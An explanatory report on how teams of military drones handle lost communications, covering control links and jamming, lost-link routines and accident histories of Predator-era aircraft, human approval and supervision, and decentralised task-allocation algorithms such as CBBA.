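# Collaborative autonomy for uncrewed aircraft when communications fail

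## Control links, jamming and the ways to tell an aircraft what to do

Collaborative autonomy is the ability of several uncrewed aircraft to work together on a task under one person's supervision. Armed forces want it partly to reduce the number of people needed to operate drones. According to the program summary for *CODE*, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), most military drones required continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. Armed forces also want collaborative autonomy because continuous control needs continuous radio contact, which an enemy can break.

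Since the 1990s, engineers have had to work out what instructions to give an uncrewed aircraft before contact ends, so that it does something useful afterwards. The Predator, an American surveillance drone of that decade, flew a stored route home when it lost touch with its crew. The same problem applies to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which the US Air Force ordered into production in June 2026. These are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters.

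### The control link and what breaks it

A control link is the radio or satellite connection between an aircraft and its operators. The uplink carries commands that tell the aircraft where to fly, where to point the camera and when to release a payload. The downlink returns video, sensor readings and the state of the aircraft. According to the textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, the uplink and downlink together also let the ground station measure the aircraft's distance and bearing, so a crew that loses the link can also lose a navigation aid.

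The simplest control link runs straight from a ground antenna to the aircraft. At the frequencies drones commonly use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the link needs a clear line of sight, and the curve of the Earth limits its range. In kilometres, that limit is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. With a ground antenna 10 metres up, the limit is about 290 kilometres for an aircraft at 4,500 metres and about 54 kilometres for one at 100 metres. Real links have shorter ranges. The Predator's worked to about 100 nautical miles, or 185 kilometres.

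Beyond that, crews relay the link through a satellite. A diagram in *Resolution 155 (WRC-15)*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, shows commands going from the ground to the satellite and then down to the aircraft, with data returning by the reverse route. Satellite engineers call every hop from Earth to space an "uplink", but here the word always means the path of commands to the aircraft. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a pilot waits at least half a second to see the result of a command.

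Distance weakens any of these links, because received power falls with the square of the range. Terrain can cut a direct link at once when an aircraft descends behind a ridge. Jamming is the deliberate transmission of noise or false signals on the frequencies a radio uses, and a jammer near the aircraft can overpower a distant operator. If the operator's transmitter is 100 kilometres from the aircraft and the jammer is 10 kilometres from it, then with similar antennas one watt from the jammer arrives as strongly as 100 watts from the operator. Designers respond with antennas that concentrate their power and sensitivity in a narrow beam. Angelopoulou (2026), in a thesis on tactical drones, examines phased-array radios that steer such beams electronically and so resist interference better. Yochim (2010) addressed the threat of jamming earlier in a US Army master's thesis, *The Vulnerabilities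 of Unmanned Aircraft System Common Data Links to Electronic Attack*.

A jammer interferes with receivers, so its signal must reach the aircraft or the satellite to block the uplink, and the satellite or the ground station to block the downlink. Crews can therefore lose one direction and keep the other. For example, they may still see live video from an aircraft that no longer receives their orders. A commander may also order radio silence for the most dangerous part of a flight, because transmissions reveal the sender's location to an enemy. Radio silence affects control much as jamming does, except that planners know when it will start and can usually choose when to end it.

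Soldiers call communications degraded when contact is slow, patchy or partly jammed, and denied when there is no usable contact for a period. Lost link means that operators can no longer command or monitor an aircraft through its control link.

### Losing the operator, the team or the satellites

A drone reported to have "lost communications" may have lost contact only with its operator and still be exchanging messages with the aircraft beside it. Collaborative autonomy depends on this link between aircraft, which benefits from the shorter distance. A neighbour 5 kilometres away is twenty times closer than an operator at 100 kilometres, so its signal arrives 400 times stronger for the same power and antennas. Many teams of aircraft use a mesh network, in which each radio passes on messages for the others, so that two aircraft with a ridge between them can communicate through a third.

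Aircraft can also lose contact with one another while their control links still work. Four drones in separate side valleys may each have a good satellite link to headquarters but no way to reach one another directly. The operator can coordinate them by hand as long as the control links last. If both kinds of contact fail, each aircraft has only the plan it carries and what its own sensors detect.

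Satellite navigation, such as GPS, is also a separate service. The aircraft only receives signals, which come from satellites some 20,000 kilometres away and are extremely faint when they arrive. A weak jammer can therefore drown them out without affecting the control link, and a drone that has lost contact with its pilot can still know its position to within a few metres. When the satellite signals are jammed, the aircraft must estimate its position from measurements of its own motion, with an error that grows over time, or match camera images to a stored map. False navigation signals, known as spoofing, can do more harm because the aircraft computes a wrong position with no sign of a fault.

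### Five ways to leave a goal with an aircraft

Flight software keeps an aircraft stable and on course. Separate software, called mission autonomy, chooses tactical actions, such as where to search next. It can only work from what people have put into it, which takes five main forms: a fixed route, a play, a scored task list, operating limits and a trained policy.

A small example shows how the forms differ. Four aircraft are searching a 40-kilometre valley for a truck-mounted air-defence radar. The radar's crew switches it on for a minute or two, then drives to a new site. The mission commander, who supervises the team while contact lasts and sets its objectives, wants to know where the radar is. Twenty minutes into the search, a jammer cuts the control link. The aircraft can still exchange messages with each other and receive satellite navigation. Then Aircraft 3 detects a radar signal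 from a side valley, and Aircraft 4 crashes.

With a fixed route, planners give each aircraft a list of waypoints, with heights, speeds and sensor settings, and the software does little more than correct for wind. After Aircraft 4 is lost, the others fly on as planned and nobody searches its strip. Aircraft 3 records the signal and continues to its next waypoint, so the commander hears of it only after the aircraft lands. The advantages are that friendly air defences know where the aircraft will be and the aircraft need no contact with each other. The emergency mission, a stored set of actions that an aircraft follows by itself after losing its link, is commonly a fixed route.

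A play is a named team tactic with set roles and triggers. For example, the trigger might be any radar signal. The aircraft that detects it keeps measuring the signal's direction, which gives a line on the map but no distance. A second aircraft flies well off to one side and measures the direction from there, and the radar lies where the two lines cross. A third climbs above the ridges to regain contact and report. Planners set the trigger, roles and geometry in advance, and the software decides which aircraft takes which role and exactly where it should fly. If one of four aircraft crashes, the other three can still fly a three-aircraft play, but they can't fly a four-aircraft play unless someone wrote a smaller version. If two radars transmit at once and no play covers that, the software has no prepared response.

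A scored task list is more flexible, because planners give each task a numerical value and the aircraft divide the tasks among themselves. For example, investigating a radar signal might be worth 100 points and searching the last unsearched sector 40, with one point subtracted for each kilometre of flight. Aircraft 3 is 8 kilometres from the signal and 5 from the sector. Aircraft 2 is 12 kilometres from the signal and 30 from the sector. If Aircraft 3 takes the signal and Aircraft 2 the sector, the team scores (100 − 8) + (40 − 30) = 102. If they swap, it scores (100 − 12) + (40 − 5) = 123. The software therefore sends Aircraft 2 to the signal, even though Aircraft 3 is closer.

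A commander who knows how quickly the truck moves off might dislike that answer. If the penalty for each kilometre flown towards a live signal is ten points instead of one, the totals become 30 and 15, and Aircraft 3 goes. The aircraft act on the commander's priorities only through these numbers, and a number that seemed reasonable during planning can lead to a strange choice in flight. A task missing from the list has no value. While the aircraft can still communicate with one another, they can do this calculation together by exchanging bids.

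Operating limits restrict where, for how long and against which kinds of target an aircraft may act. In the valley, they might let the aircraft act only against radars, only in the main valley and only until 14:00. Limits only rule actions out, so the aircraft also needs another form of goal to make it do anything. Limits can also prevent useful actions. If the planners drew the boundary along the main valley, Aircraft 3 may not enter the side valley, however strong the signal.

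A trained policy is software that selects an action directly from what the aircraft's sensors and messages report. Developers choose the range of situations to train on and a reward, such as points for locating a radar and a penalty for each lost aircraft. They then run simulated missions, perhaps millions of them, and adjust the software towards behaviour that earns a high reward. In the valley, the policy selects every turn and climb. It may respond to the signal and the crash with a manoeuvre no planner would have thought of. It may also do badly if no training mission included a side valley, and it has no list of waypoints or scores that would reveal this weakness beforehand. A few minutes before take-off, a commander can still change a task's value from 100 to 50, but changing what a policy aims at usually means more training, unless its developers made the goal an adjustable input.

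The three losses affect these forms differently. A fixed route still works when aircraft cannot communicate with each other, but it needs an accurate position, as do limits drawn on a map. Plays and scored lists need the team to agree on who is doing what. If Aircraft 2 and 3 cannot communicate, both may fly to the signal while the last sector stays unsearched. Designers usually combine the forms, for example by using a scored list within operating limits and a fixed route home when fuel runs low.

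### Commander's intent

Armies have long used commander's intent to guide subordinates who lose contact. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual ADP 6-0, following joint doctrine, defines it as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" together with the military end state the commander desires. It allows subordinates to pursue that result without further orders when events depart from the plan. It may include key tasks for the force as a whole, but it should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels of command down can remember. It also sets the limits of subordinates' initiative. Within those limits, subordinates who cannot contact their commander must depart from orders that no longer suit the situation. Officers are supposed to deliver the intent in person where possible, so that listeners can ask what it means. *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, an article in the Marine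 Corps Association's journal, adds that the more likely communications are to be degraded, the greater a commander's obligation to give subordinates clear and concise intent.

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) retells an episode that resembles lost link, from the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American carrier aircraft flew beyond radio range of their ships. Lieutenant Commander Clarence McClusky led dive bombers to the coordinates he had been given and found empty sea. He kept searching although fuel was running low, saw a Japanese destroyer, and followed it to the enemy carriers. His bombers and a squadron from another ship, which arrived at the same moment by chance, fatally damaged three of them. Lieutenant Commander John Waldron had also used his initiative that morning and found the carriers, but he attacked without fighter cover and lost every aircraft in his squadron.

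At the empty coordinates, a drone with a fixed route would have turned for home, and one with a scored list would have followed the destroyer only if somebody had given destroyers a value. McClusky knew the purpose of the search. In the valley, the purpose might be to let transport aircraft cross at dawn without being tracked. A human crew told this could work out that a radar that has driven away for good is no longer worth chasing, and that one in the side valley matters if its beam reaches the transports' path. Each of the five forms contains instructions, numbers or training that somebody derived from the purpose, not the purpose itself, so it works only as far as that person foresaw the situation.

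### Approval and supervision

A drone's software can act under two main degrees of human control. Under approval, with a human "in the loop", the software proposes an action and waits for a person's consent. Under supervision, with a human "on the loop", the software acts while a person watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches approval to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and supervision to operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

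Labels are a poor guide to which kind of control applies. DARPA used the term "supervisory control" in CODE, but described aircraft that would recommend team actions for a supervisor to approve or disapprove. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to engage a target.

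Both arrangements need a working link in both directions. If the link fails, software that needs approval waits for an answer that cannot come, while supervised software carries on and nobody can stop it. A person can also give approval before contact ends. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before it dives, could pursue a target the operator had already selected even after the data connection failed. Planners therefore have to decide beforehand what an aircraft should do if it loses contact. If Aircraft 2 carries a missile, it might hold fire, attack only the radar the commander approved, or attack any radar it finds.

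Pentagon policy limits that choice but does not settle it. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean constant control. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or obtain more operator input, which it cannot do if it has lost its link.

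### Live, virtual and constructive tests

Few programs can afford to fly a full team of aircraft against a realistic enemy, so they mix real and simulated forces in one exercise. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, defines live simulation as real people operating real systems, and virtual simulation as real people operating simulated ones. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* explains that in constructive simulation both the people and the equipment are simulated. For CODE's flight demonstrations, DARPA planned to combine several real stand-in aircraft on a mesh radio network with a number of virtual ones.

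A test of this kind can show that the software divides work sensibly among more aircraft than the engineers have available, that it runs on a real aircraft's computer, and that one person can keep up with the team. Engineers can repeat the valley search a hundred times with the crash at a different moment each time. However, the simulated part behaves only as its programmers wrote it. If a computer sends Aircraft 3 a simulated radar detection, the test doesn't show whether its receiver would have picked up a real radar. If the engineers simulate jamming by having the software discard messages, they learn how the aircraft respond to lost messages but little about how the radios cope with a real jammer as the aircraft bank and pass behind ridges. A result from "twelve aircraft in denied communications" may therefore come from two real aircraft and ten simulated ones, with software blocking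 their messages.

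## Lost-link routines in the Predator generation

The Predator's stored route home was typical of its time. The Air Force's larger Reaper, the Army's small Shadow and the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter all had a version of it. Whatever the mission, the route was meant only to keep the aircraft out of the way until a crew could regain control, or to bring it down where it would do no harm.

### From lost signal to landing

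According to *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, an operators' document for flights in American airspace, the Shadow takes no action for the first 15 seconds after losing contact. It then flies straight to a holding point that planners chose before launch, at 2,000 feet above the ground or at its assigned height if that is lower. It circles there for up to an hour. If contact has not returned by then, the software stops the engine, which could otherwise damage the parachute, and opens the parachute. The parachute works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, which probably explains the height limit.

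The aircraft waits before starting its lost-link routine because a radio link can drop for a second or two when the aircraft banks and its body blocks the antenna. Without a delay, it would break off its work each time. But a long delay would keep it flying under an old command, and at the Predator's cruising speed of 84 miles per hour, it covers about 560 metres in 15 seconds. The stored height affects radio range as well as clearance over hills. Climbing from 100 to 1,500 metres roughly triples the distance at which a ground antenna has a line of sight to the aircraft.

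Larger drones that lose their link usually fly towards home, because a second crew there can reach them by direct radio. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Predator loss in 2011 describes how a crew at the aircraft's own airfield launches it by direct radio, then hands it to a crew in the United States, who fly it by satellite and hand it back for landing. An aircraft that has lost its satellite link can therefore regain contact by coming within range of the airfield's antenna. Graham Warwick reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal that the Predator B drones patrolling the Mexican border in 2006 had a similar routine. They flew through emergency waypoints to a loiter area nearer base, waited 30 minutes, and then came down in an area chosen beforehand.

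In December 2014, one Reaper crew used this arrangement deliberately after the aircraft's starter-generator failed. According to US Air Force investigators, the crew programmed a route to an emergency landing crew, then switched off the satellite link to save battery power. The landing crew took control when the aircraft came within range, but the battery was by then too weak for a safe landing, so supervisors told them to ditch the aircraft in the mountains.

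### How a route goes out of date

On the Predator, the pilot flying the mission enters the emergency mission and must keep it up to date. For example, a pilot might enter one at noon, while the aircraft circles a town with flat ground between it and the first waypoint. By six o'clock the aircraft might have followed a vehicle 120 kilometres east, putting a ridge 3,500 metres high in the way. If the link then failed, the aircraft would turn towards the waypoint at its stored height of 3,000 metres and hit the ridge, even though the software worked correctly and the route was safe when the pilot entered it.

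A route can also become unsuitable while the aircraft stays in the same place. A storm may move across it, another unit may start using the airspace, or, after 20 hours in the air, the aircraft may no longer have enough fuel for a longer route. Predator flights were long enough for these changes to matter. The flight that ended in the 2011 loss was planned to last 22 hours, and five crews had already flown the aircraft. Each new crew took over the existing route along with the aircraft. On 4 September 2017, a Predator lost link within a minute of a crew change, so an earlier crew had almost certainly written any emergency mission aboard.

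### When only one direction fails

The Predator's software began the emergency mission when the aircraft stopped receiving commands. If commands still arrived but video and flight data stopped coming back, the software did nothing, and the crew had to act.

The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash of 2 February 2016 shows how badly a link failure could go. A Predator was returning early with a weak turbocharger, and the local crew had taken control to land it. During the descent the pilot lowered the landing gear and selected landing configuration, which switches off the autopilot's stall protection. Seconds later the video began to break up, and the pilot soon announced that they had lost link. They had lost only the downlink, and when the sensor operator tested the camera controls, they still worked.

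For the next 79 seconds the pilot kept flying the aircraft from a display that was partly frozen and partly wrong. The sensor operator called out a stall. The pilot commanded a hard left yaw, and the aircraft rolled into a spin. The pilot had the sensor operator switch off the ground transmitter only after the spin began, hoping the aircraft would recover and fly its emergency mission. It hit a cultivated field about a minute later. Nobody was hurt.

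The crew had a checklist for losing the downlink above 2,000 feet, and following it would have started the emergency mission. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Orzechowski, who led the investigation, concluded that this would probably have saved the aircraft. The pilot held back because the route to the emergency orbit crossed a populated area and the pilot feared that the engine could not carry the aircraft past it. Orzechowski disagreed, since the aircraft had held level flight at 10,000 feet. Still, the pilot's fear reflected a weakness of stored routes, which are planned for aircraft with healthy engines.

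Crews therefore have to turn a partial loss of link into a complete one, giving up the only control they have. The crew in 2011 correctly disabled the command link when their downlink failed. Crews were still doing this in August 2025, when an MQ-9A Reaper lost link below 2,000 feet during a forced landing and its crew disabled the command link as the checklist required, according to the US Air Force's board report. The board attributed the accident itself to a fuel control fault.

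Engineers could automate the decision to start the emergency mission when the downlink fails, but the aircraft can't detect that failure on its own. Its software can tell when commands stop reaching its receiver, but only the ground station can tell when flight data stops arriving. The ground station would have to send regular confirmations that it was receiving the data, and the aircraft would start its emergency mission when the confirmations stopped. This would cause more false alarms, since a fault in either direction could then end a mission. Someone would also have to decide how much data loss counts as a failure, because in 2016 the data came and went for more than a minute. In American civil practice, the failure of either link counts as lost link, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training guide for pilots.

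A link that returns briefly can also cause harm. On 2 August 2010 a Fire Scout on a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. Instead of returning to base as programmed, it flew roughly 20 miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators moved to another ground station and regained control, as FlightGlobal (2010) reported. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and changed the code. The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as the lost-link routine was about to begin and cancelled it, so the helicopter kept flying.

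The headline exaggerated the danger, since a Navy spokesman told NBC4 Washington that the aircraft was still about 40 miles from the city. The helicopter's transponder, which identifies it on controllers' screens, also signalled lost communications throughout. Still, the fault shows that a single message is weak evidence that a link has recovered. It would be safer to keep the emergency mission running until contact had held for some time.

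### When the aircraft itself has failed

Between 2009 and 2017, at least seven Predators lost link and did not return. In most of these cases the emergency mission probably could not have brought the aircraft back, because whatever cut the link also disabled it.

The US Air Force's board report on the Predator crash of 21 August 2017 suggests that the lost satellite link was a symptom of another failure, although Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) named it as the cause. The aircraft was flying normally at 13,000 feet when the crew lost contact, and there is no sign that it began its emergency mission. The manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the problem to the primary control module, a flight-critical unit that technicians had fitted only six days earlier, after its predecessor malfunctioned. The lost link was the first symptom the crew saw, and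 they were still working through it when radar controllers told them the aircraft had crashed.

Two weeks later, on 4 September, it happened again, 16 hours into a flight. The crew asked radar controllers and a nearby fighter to search around the last known position and along the emergency route. According to the US Air Force's board report, they found nothing they could identify with certainty, and nobody found the wreck. The board president could not say what had happened after the link failed. Either a sudden failure like the one in August or a flight in some other direction would be consistent with the evidence.

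The 2011 loss over Afghanistan was similar. The aircraft was about 20 nautical miles from the local crew, within range of their radio. Controllers looked for it on radar within three minutes and saw nothing. General Atomics concluded that a single catastrophic failure had most likely disabled both the data link and the flight controls. It listed several parts that could each cause this by failing, including two circuit boards in the control module and the module's power cable.

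The other four cases are less informative. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's main combat organisation, reported that searchers found a Predator, lost in April 2009, downwind of its last position. The US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) covers a Predator that disappeared that May for reasons the accident board could not establish. Investigators suspected a loss of power in a September 2012 crash, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cause of Predator Crash Remains a Mystery* (2013). In June 2015 a fuel leak caught fire on a fourth aircraft and damaged its data link, electrical system and flight controls. US Air Force investigators concluded that the aircraft could then not fly its lost-link route.

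These crashes are a poor guide to how often the routine works, because accident boards investigate crashes and not flights in which a drone circles for ten minutes and reconnects. The Register described lost link in 2010 as a routine event that seldom had serious consequences. The crashes are an even poorer guide to jamming. Where investigators settled on a cause, it was a broken aircraft, whereas a jammed aircraft is usually working properly and can still follow its programmed instructions. The crashes do show that stored instructions cannot help when a component that carries both the link and the flight controls breaks.

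On 13 September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and it headed for the border with Tajikistan. In a statement issued at the time, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the US Air Force disclosed only that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), an F-15E fighter hit the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile, and the Reaper's controller, who regained contact at the last minute, steered it into a mountainside. An Air Force spokesman told Smithsonian Magazine that commanders gave the order only after trying everything else. Why the Reaper did not follow its lost-link routine is unclear, but commanders were willing to lose the aircraft to stop it from going somewhere unplanned.

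### What air traffic controllers need

Air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear of a drone that nobody is flying if they know where it will go. They lacked that information in April 2006, when a border-patrol Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the pilot had moved control from one console to another without using the checklist and accidentally shut off the fuel. Without an engine, the drone could not follow its stored route to the loiter area, and it came down within 300 feet of a house. Controllers did not know its exact position for several hours, according to FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs* (2007). In a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, the NTSB made five recommendations on how controllers should handle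 drones.

American operators are expected to decide in advance what an aircraft will do if it loses its link. According to CFI Notebook, a lost-link plan should give at least the route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and places where the aircraft may end its flight if it cannot be recovered. When the link fails, some transponders switch automatically to code 7400, which controllers recognise as lost link. Older ones may still send 7600, the general code for lost communications. The controller looks up the plan in the aircraft's certificate or flight permission, clears the way for the aircraft and tells a supervisor. If the aircraft departs from the plan, the controller handles it under emergency rules.

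Lost-link plans varied a good deal. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, noted that the FAA agreed on procedures separately for each aircraft and mission, and they tested whether the differences mattered to controllers. Twelve retired controllers each worked ten 17-minute runs of a simulated busy sector near Los Angeles with one drone in it. In some runs nothing went wrong. In others the drone lost link and turned back after one minute, turned back after eight, or kept to its planned course. In another version it made an emergency landing because of falling oil pressure.

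The researchers had expected sudden turns and descents to cause trouble, but found no significant effect on safety, efficiency or workload. Aircraft came too close to each other 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after a minute and 0.46 times when it made the emergency landing. With only twelve participants, chance could easily produce that difference. The result is reassuring about the choice of route, but less so about unexpected behavior. The simulated drone always followed its plan, unlike the drones at Nogales and over Maryland, and a scripted operator contacted the controller each time.

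Small drones have simpler defaults. Many hover, return to their take-off point or land where they are, and open-source autopilots such as PX4 and ArduPilot let the owner choose among such actions. Any of them may be adequate for a hobbyist in a park, but returning home can fail in the same way as a Predator's route. A drone launched from a moving boat may return to where the boat was ten minutes ago. Landing on the spot is safe over an empty field but dangerous over a motorway. The right default depends on what is below the drone, which the person who sets it may not know in advance.

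### The cost of going home

Controllers and people on the ground benefit when a drone does the same thing every time it loses its link, but that predictability hurts a commander at war. If the four aircraft searching the valley for an air-defence radar carry Predator-style emergency missions, the jammer ends the search within seconds, without the enemy hitting any of them. All four turn for home, although they can still exchange messages and could have kept searching.

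This drawback mattered little in Afghanistan, because nobody there could jam the links on any scale. Most interruptions were brief, so circling until the link returned was sensible. A jammer, however, can stay on for as long as its crew has fuel. If a Shadow's holding point is within the jammer's range, an hour of jamming is enough to make the aircraft come down by parachute. Planners can move the holding point further back, but they have to guess before take-off where the jammer will be. An enemy who has watched a predictable route a few times can also place a gun beneath it.

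The third lost-link procedure in the NASA-led simulation by Fern and colleagues, keeping to the planned course, is a modest improvement because the aircraft in the valley would at least finish their strips. But they would also fly on if the commander cancelled the search or friendly aircraft moved into the area, because nobody could tell them. A drone's plan becomes more outdated the longer it works alone.

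Planners can mix the two defaults by place, so that an aircraft goes home if it loses link over friendly territory and carries on if it loses link past a certain line. The aircraft still has a fixed plan past that line, where the plan is most likely to be out of date. DARPA started CODE in 2014, promising to go beyond the last programmed mission. The designers of the new combat drones face the same choice for aircraft that may carry missiles.

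## Auctions and consensus: dividing tasks over a broken network

If the four aircraft in the valley had carried a scored task list instead of a route home, they could have divided the rest of the search among themselves, provided they had a way to agree on who did what without a commander or a lead aircraft. Engineers developed several such methods during the 2000s, partly with funding from the US Air Force. The best known is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*.

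### Planners and auctioneers

In the simplest arrangement, every aircraft sends its position and fuel state to a single planning computer, which works out the best division of tasks and sends back orders. The calculation grows quickly, since there are about a billion ways to divide ten targets among four aircraft if the order of each aircraft's visits counts. For a jammed team, the more serious weakness is that every aircraft needs contact with the planning computer.

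Aircraft can divide tasks without a central planner by first agreeing on the facts, such as where everyone is and which targets remain. Each then runs the same planning program and gets the same answer. However, Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* that there is no limit on how long agreement may take, and that the aircraft cannot reach it while the network is split.

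Auctions need less information because aircraft do not need to know how the others calculate their bids. In market-based task allocation, each aircraft bids for a task based on its own position, fuel and sensors, and the highest bidder gets the task. But a conventional auction has an auctioneer, and an aircraft that cannot reach the auctioneer cannot bid. In *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020) compared six auction algorithms over unreliable links between auctioneer and bidders. They found that many auctions perform about equally well when communication is perfect but get worse in different ways as it fails. Tests with reliable communication are therefore a poor guide to choosing an auction for an unreliable network.

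In the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), aircraft bid for tasks without an auctioneer, passing bids from neighbour to neighbour until they all know the highest bid for each task. They have to agree only on the bids, not on all the information used to calculate them.

### An auction for two targets

Suppose aircraft A and B can each take one target. A scores 9 for target 1 and 7 for target 2, and B scores 8 and 3. Both bid for target 1 because it gives each its higher score. A wins with 9, B takes target 2, and the team's total is 12.

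The best possible total is 15, with A on target 2 and B on target 1. Switching to that plan would lower A's score by 2 points and raise B's by 5, but the aircraft never compare these changes because each chooses by its own scores. A central planner that could reach both aircraft would find the better plan.

If the link fails before A and B exchange bids, both fly to target 1, leaving target 2 unvisited. The team gets credit for target 1 only once, so the total is 9.

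A link that fails in only one direction may do no harm, as long as the losing bidder hears that it has lost. If A's bid reaches B but B's never reaches A, B still learns that A's 9 beats its own 8 and moves to target 2. If B's bid reaches A but A's never reaches B, both aircraft fly to target 1, even though A knows both bids. A failure after the exchange has no effect until the plan has to change, because both aircraft already know their targets.

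### Building and releasing a bundle

CBBA extends this auction to aircraft that each take several tasks. Each aircraft keeps a bundle, which lists its tasks in the order it added them, and a path, which lists the same tasks in the order it will fly to them. It also records the highest bid it knows of for every task and which aircraft made that bid.

In the first phase, each aircraft builds its bundle one task at a time. For every task it does not yet hold, it calculates how much the task would add to the total score of its path. It tries the task at each position in the path and keeps the best result:

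gain from task j = the largest value, over all positions n, of S(path with j inserted at n) − S(path)

Here S is the total score of a path. Choi and colleagues used scores that shrink with the time an aircraft takes to arrive. For example, each target might be worth 10 points at take-off and lose a tenth of its remaining value every minute. Aircraft A is 2 minutes from target X and 4 minutes from target Y, and the targets are 3 minutes apart. Flying straight to X would earn A 8.1 points and flying straight to Y would earn 6.6, so A adds X to its path first. Visiting Y after X, at minute 5, would add 5.9 points. Visiting Y first would delay X until minute 7, and the total would rise by only 3.2. A therefore puts Y second and bids 5.9 for it.

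An aircraft may add a task only if its gain from the task is higher than the highest bid it knows of for that task. It picks the qualifying task with the largest gain and records itself as the winner. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can win no more tasks.

In the second phase, each aircraft sends its lists to its neighbours (the aircraft it can reach directly), along with timestamps showing how recent its information about each teammate is. For each task, the receiver updates its entry if the sender has a higher bid or more recent information. It resets the entry to empty if the two lists contradict each other, as when A's list names B as the winner and B's list names A. Otherwise it leaves the entry unchanged.

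An aircraft that finds it has lost a task must also release every task it added to its bundle after that one. If another aircraft outbids A for X with a bid of 9, A's bid of 5.9 for Y is out of date, because A calculated it assuming it would go to X first. Flying straight to Y is worth 6.6, so A releases Y and can bid 6.6 for it. The two phases alternate until the lists stop changing.

### The conditions behind the guarantees

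Choi and colleagues proved that CBBA settles on a conflict-free assignment, in which no task goes to two aircraft, if adding one task to an aircraft's list never raises the gain from another. This condition is called diminishing marginal gain. Scores that shrink with time meet it, because A cannot reach Y sooner by way of X than by flying straight there.

Scores that subtract points for distance can violate the condition the proof relies on. Suppose two radar sites, each worth 100 points, lie next to each other 50 kilometres away, and each kilometre flown subtracts a point. Either site alone is worth 50 points. But once an aircraft is going to the first, the second is worth nearly 100, because it adds almost no distance. The proof then no longer applies, and aircraft may keep outbidding each other. This scoring caused no trouble in the first valley example because each aircraft there took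 only one task.

The proof also assumes that the network stays connected and unchanged and that the aircraft exchange messages in step. The time to reach agreement then depends on the network's diameter, the number of hops between the two aircraft furthest apart in it. As Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, CBBA needs at most as many rounds as the number of tasks multiplied by the diameter. No aircraft can beat the highest bid of all, and after one round for each hop every aircraft has heard it. The same then happens with the highest bid among the remaining tasks, and so on. If four aircraft share eight tasks and can all hear each other, the limit is 8 rounds. If ridges force them to pass messages along a line, the diameter is 3 and the limit is 24.

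Links may come and go during the auction, provided that the links available over some limited period together connect the whole team. If a jammer permanently splits the team, each part can finish its own auction, but two parts may assign the same task.

CBBA also guarantees at least half of the best possible total score, provided that the scores have diminishing marginal gain and the aircraft have accurate information. The reason is easiest to see when each aircraft takes one task. The highest bid wins and rules out at most two assignments in the best plan. These are the winner's trip to a different target and another aircraft's trip to the winner's target. Neither can score more than the winning bid, so the auction always gains at least half of what it gives up. In the two-target example, A's bid of 9 ruled out assignments worth 7 and 8.

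The result can come close to that limit. If A scored 10 for target 1 and 9.9 for target 2, and B scored 9.9 and 0, the auction would give A target 1 for a total score of 10, while the best plan would total 19.8.

In standard CBBA, every aircraft broadcasts in every round, which crowds the radio channel and gives an enemy more transmissions to locate. Sao and colleagues let an aircraft broadcast only when its list of bids or winners has changed. In simulations with 5 to 50 agents, this cut transmissions by up to 52 percent, and the guarantees still held on a connected, unchanging network. But the repetition in standard CBBA is useful over a poor link, because an aircraft that misses a message gets the same information in the next round. With Sao and colleagues' method, it might have to wait until the sender's lists change again.

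*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026) describes robots that start negotiating mainly after events such as a finished task, a failed action or a new target. In simulation, they completed about as many tasks as robots that communicated heavily, often with a tenth of the traffic.

### What lost messages do

MIT researchers adapted CBBA in 2010 so that aircraft no longer had to work in step. In the asynchronous version, ACBBA, each aircraft bids and transmits when it is ready, and timestamps help the others tell which message is newer. *Performance of the asynchronous consensus based bundle algorithm in lossy network environments* (Rantanen, Modares and colleagues, 2018) began testing ACBBA under realistic radio conditions in a drone network simulator. The follow-up, *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (Rantanen, Mastronarde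 and colleagues, 2019), showed that ACBBA assigned the same task to more than one robot, wasting effort and failing to prevent the conflicts it was designed to avoid. It also explored changes to the network that might reduce the problem.

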